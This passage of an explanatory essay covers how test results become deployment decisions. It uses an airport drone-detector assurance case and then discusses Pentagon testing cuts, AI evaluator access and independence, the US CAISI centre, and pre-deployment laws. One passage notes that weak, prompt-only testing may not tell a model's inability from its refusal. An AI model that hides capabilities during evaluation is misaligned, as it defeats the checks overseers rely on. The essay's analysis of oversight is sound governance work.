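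Companies also learn more about the models they release than about those they hold back. Users may discover that a released model should have failed its test, but if a test wrongly blocks a model, nobody finds out that it would have been safe, because it is never used.

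## How do test results become a decision to deploy?

Someone has to decide whether the results are good enough, either by following a rule or by weighing all the evidence. The airport's managers might have 299 clean test flights, a hired pilot's list of tricks, complaints from the night shift and a manufacturer's offer that expires on Friday. Before deciding, they can at least write down what they think the evidence shows.

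### An assurance case for the drone detector

The safety cases that California requires from self-driving car companies are one kind of assurance case, a term that covers arguments of this sort for any system and any claim. A short one for the detector might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a drone enters the protected zone, the tower gets a warning in time at least 94% of the time |
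| Evidence | The detector caught all 299 drones in a trial with the estimated mix of real traffic. In 60 unannounced drills, ordinary guards always reached the tower within 60 seconds of an alert |
| Argument | The trial puts the detector's miss rate below 1%, and the drills put the guards' failure rate below 5%, each with 95% confidence. A drone needs 150 seconds to reach the runway, and the detector and the guard together take at most 75 |
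| Remaining doubts | The airport estimated the mix of traffic from sightings, which probably leave out many small drones. The guards may have guessed that drills were coming |
| Expiry | The case lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the manufacturer retrains the model, the airport moves a sensor, or spotters find 6 misses among 200 drones |

The airport can claim only 94%, although the contract requires 99% from the detector. The upper limits on the failure rates, 1% for the detector and 5% for the guards, add up to 6%. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the airport can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Testing the detector with more drones would hardly raise the 94%, because even a flawless detector would leave the guards' 5%. To lower the guards' limit to 1%, the airport would need 299 drills in which every alert got through.

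Writing out the argument also exposes its assumptions. The 150-second figure is based on a drone flying at 20 metres per second. A racing drone at 40 metres per second would arrive in 75 seconds, the longest the detector and the guard may take together. The airport may decide that racing drones are too rare to matter, but a reader of the case can see the assumption and object to it.

People can also write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger, and that many people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. One remedy is to have someone argue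 against the case, and to judge that person by the gaps they find.

### Binding thresholds or overall judgement?

Suppose the detector has caught all 299 drones, so it meets the 1% limit. A hired pilot then finds that the detector loses drones flying below 10 metres along a railway cutting north of the runway. His drone gets past it on 9 of his next 10 attempts.

If the contract mentions only the 1% limit, the airport has to accept the detector regardless of the cutting. If the contract also forbids any repeatable way past the detector, the airport has to reject it, even if one more camera would fix the weakness. Either rule gives a clear answer, but that answer depends on what the contract's writers anticipated.

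Managers who use their judgement can ask who would fly along the cutting. If 50 drones a year stray into the zone and one in 500 takes that route, the detector will miss a stray there about once in 11 years. A pilot who wants to hit an aircraft is a bigger worry, because he could choose that route deliberately once he found out about it. The managers might therefore buy the detector and add a camera.

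But the same freedom lets managers do what they already wanted. A manager who is tired of closing the runway can call the cutting an exotic case, one who prefers the rival's product can call it a fatal flaw, and both can cite the pilot's log. A year later, an auditor can check whether the airport followed a binding threshold by counting the misses, but if the managers used judgement, the auditor can check only whether they looked at the evidence and gave reasons.

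A binding rule is also easier to follow under a deadline. If a manufacturer's offer expires on Friday, a manager can say that the contract requires a refusal. A manager with discretion has to defend the refusal personally, perhaps to a boss who has already announced the new system.

Judgement is more useful than a binding threshold when the test turns out to be faulty. If the drones' position logs were wrong by 200 metres, or if a third of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a binding threshold still bases the decision on a meaningless score, while people using judgement can set the score aside. They can also act on a problem that no threshold covers, as OpenAI apparently did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. However, people look much harder for faults in a test that went against them, so anyone allowed to discount an unfavourable result should have to check favourable results just as closely.

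Binding thresholds therefore work best when the test is good and the pressure to deploy is strong, while judgement works best when the test is poor and there is little pressure. The airport is fairly close to the first situation. AI companies often have poor tests and strong pressure, so neither approach is safe for them on its own.

### Minimums, restrictions and waivers

The airport could combine the threshold with a panel's judgement by making the threshold a binding minimum. The panel can't overrule the result if a detector fails to meet the 1% limit. If the detector meets the limit, the panel considers everything else and may still reject it. If the test wrongly passes 5% of bad detectors and the panel spots half of them, false acceptance falls to 2.5%. But false rejections rise if the panel also turns away one good detector in ten out of excess caution.

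The panel could approve the detector for restricted use, with the airport relying on it everywhere except the railway cutting and posting a spotter there. A restriction has to match the weakness. Limiting the detector to daylight wouldn't help, because the pilot got through by day. Restrictions also tend to loosen over time, for example when somebody wants the spotter for another job after six quiet months.

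A written waiver suits a system that has missed a requirement but people need anyway. It should name the requirement, give the reason for setting it aside, describe what will protect people in the meantime, and state when the waiver expires. If the contract forbids any repeatable way past the detector, the airport's operations director could sign a waiver until 1 March, with a spotter at the cutting and a new camera on order. If the camera hasn't arrived by then, the airport goes back to its old arrangements.

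One named person should be responsible for the waiver. If a committee signs, each member can later say that the others insisted. The airport should also count its waivers, because if nine of the last ten systems needed one, either the requirement is wrong or nobody takes it seriously.

These arrangements all still depend on people who are willing to report bad news and secure enough to do so. The US military has had an independent office to report such news since 1983, but cut it sharply in 2025.

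### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, to drop all functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian staff. The office went from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

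The shorter list makes the loss of oversight look larger than it was, because some programmes had finished testing and others had merged or ended. DOT&E removed still others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. But the office lost staff faster than programmes. It had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts, almost six just after them and about four in January 2026. These ratios are rough because some of the posts are administrative.

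The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps in expertise. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months because the department had stopped work on the contract with the organisation that stored it.

The office also lost seniority. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished those posts, and lower-ranking staff now do the deputies' work on top of their own. The loss of seniority may matter as much as the numbers, because a deputy director sometimes has to tell a general that a weapon doesn't work.

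GAO's auditors reported a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but they reported no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because such faults can take years to appear and the office has fewer people to find them.

Some programmes also get little attention from DOT&E because they use a faster route to production, which the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 such programmes. Its staff worried that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes.

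On 30 July 2026 the office also removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. The department said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Authorised staff can still read the reports on a secure site.

The department's worry is reasonable, since facts that are harmless separately can be useful together. But the old reports had been public for years and any serious adversary could have copied them, so withdrawing them mainly affects journalists, researchers and the public. Members of Congress objected in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) that the law requires DOT&E to send them an unclassified version of every report without distribution controls. A defence analyst at the Project on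 Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bloomberg that a 2011 law also requires the department to post such reports online.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he gave a broader argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department would accept more disappointing purchases so that troops did not have to fight with old equipment. This can be right, because the break-even failure rate for a replacement goes up if keeping the existing system does harm.

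GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) also found that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. But another GAO report recommends a different remedy, using practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated short rounds. It found that the test policies covering most weapons spending largely leave these out. The practices could save time because engineers would find faults while they were still easy to fix. However, a small office of testers with many programmes has less time to join each one early.

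The Pentagon takes the argument for speed further with AI. Its January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release, according to War on the Rocks. The strategy also created a board that can waive any testing requirement not set by law. Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning the harm from AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

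Whether he is right depends on the job. A model that summarises supply reports can make mistakes that a clerk will catch, so waiting three months for a better test might do more harm than it prevents. A model that ranks targets can get people killed. One deadline for both is hard to justify, unless the department adopts the model for the safer jobs first and extends its use as results come in.

Thirty days include about 21 working days. According to the voluntary standard for evaluators mentioned earlier, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Even if testers began on the day of release, they would finish about a day before the deadline, with no time to repair anything. The department could save time by reusing earlier test results, but a new model may fail in new ways.

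It could also rely on the companies' own results, and the commentary in War on the Rocks argues that it already depends too heavily on its suppliers' benchmarks. The latest public test figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, date from 2024 and show that it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but outsiders have no independent results to check.

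In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

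The six projects with identified risks may not be the worst, because their teams had at least looked for risks. The three without a clear answer on monitoring are more worrying, although some projects were at an early stage. GAO selected the ten projects, so the answers can't show how common these problems are among the other 290 or more. Most of the ten had at least begun to follow the principles.

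The division meant to help such projects had filled 3 of its 10 posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council for sharing advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council might have eased. The department agreed to give the council a written charter and address the staff shortage.

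### Who checks the AI companies?

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to the frontier models they test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine everything inside the model and train it further.

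Deeper access matters most for hazard ceilings, because a weak test tends to make a dangerous model look safe. Evaluators who can only send prompts may not know whether a model is unable to answer or is refusing, but they can find out if they are able to retrain it to stop refusing. Evaluators who get no access before release have to test the public version with all its safeguards on, and any warning they give comes too late to affect the release.

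Companies have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of the safeguards, and staff have to spend time supervising the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs and secure rooms. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access for models with much greater capabilities. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide before the evaluation whether an update is minor, and that is normally the company.

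Outside evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator who demands a month may get nothing, and the company can ask somebody else.

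Evaluators also have ties to the companies. METR takes no payment from them for its evaluations, but it gets free use of their models, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms.

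These ties don't show that anyone has softened a result. In a small field, most people who know enough to evaluate models have worked with someone who builds them. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, but they can't tell how much to discount a favourable finding. It would help more if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator and decided how much time and access the evaluator gets.

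### The US government's testing centre

A government could take on this role, and the United States has a small centre that tests AI models before release. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

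CAISI's testing depends on voluntary agreements with companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed sources, reports that in June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre continued to test models internally.

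The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. According to two unnamed former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the administration recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

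The centre would be more useful if it had more influence. Transformer found that it played only a small part in the government's decisions to restrict exports of two Anthropic models and delay an OpenAI release, although the centre seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days earlier. Nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to follow its advice. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). That would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not by itself make anyone act on its test results.

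The new Executive Order 14409 gives the main role to national security agencies, which are to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model reaches a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers to provide it for up to 30 days before they release it to their first trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

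The agency has good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. The reason for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. The airport can publish its 1% limit without telling the manufacturer which routes the pilots will fly. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check whether the agency applied the same threshold to two companies or changed it after seeing a result.

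The federation proposes that research centres funded by the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Because they depend on the government, they would protect less well against pressure from the White House than from companies. Their assessments would also add time to each release.

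### What the law requires before deployment

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some testing or disclosure, but they mostly leave the pass threshold to the developer:

| Where | What the law or policy requires | Who sets the pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and reduce serious risks | The developer |
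| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring | Developers test the system before sale against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance | The developer, who must choose thresholds suited to the purpose |
| California | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model | The developer |
| New York and Illinois | Similar to California | The developer |
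| US federal agencies | Agencies test high-impact AI and assess its effects before using it | The agency |

Some of these duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed those for high-risk uses to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (Mondaq, April 2026).

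The EU's rule for high-risk uses is closest to the method used by armed forces and medical regulators, because developers must set their thresholds before they test. A developer could still choose an easy threshold, and a regulator who objected would have to show that it did not suit the system's purpose. For general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access to define that word.

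California's law SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and gives the state ways to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later rules while AI is changing quickly. The law can also make a company's own threshold binding, since the state can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework. The developer may change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives some protection against quiet changes, though a company can still lower its standard openly and give a poor reason.

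The rules for the federal government's own AI come from M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office. It covers high-impact uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care, and sets no minimum test score. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system but must explain why in writing and track the waivers. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, so it would not cover a Pentagon model for ranking targets.
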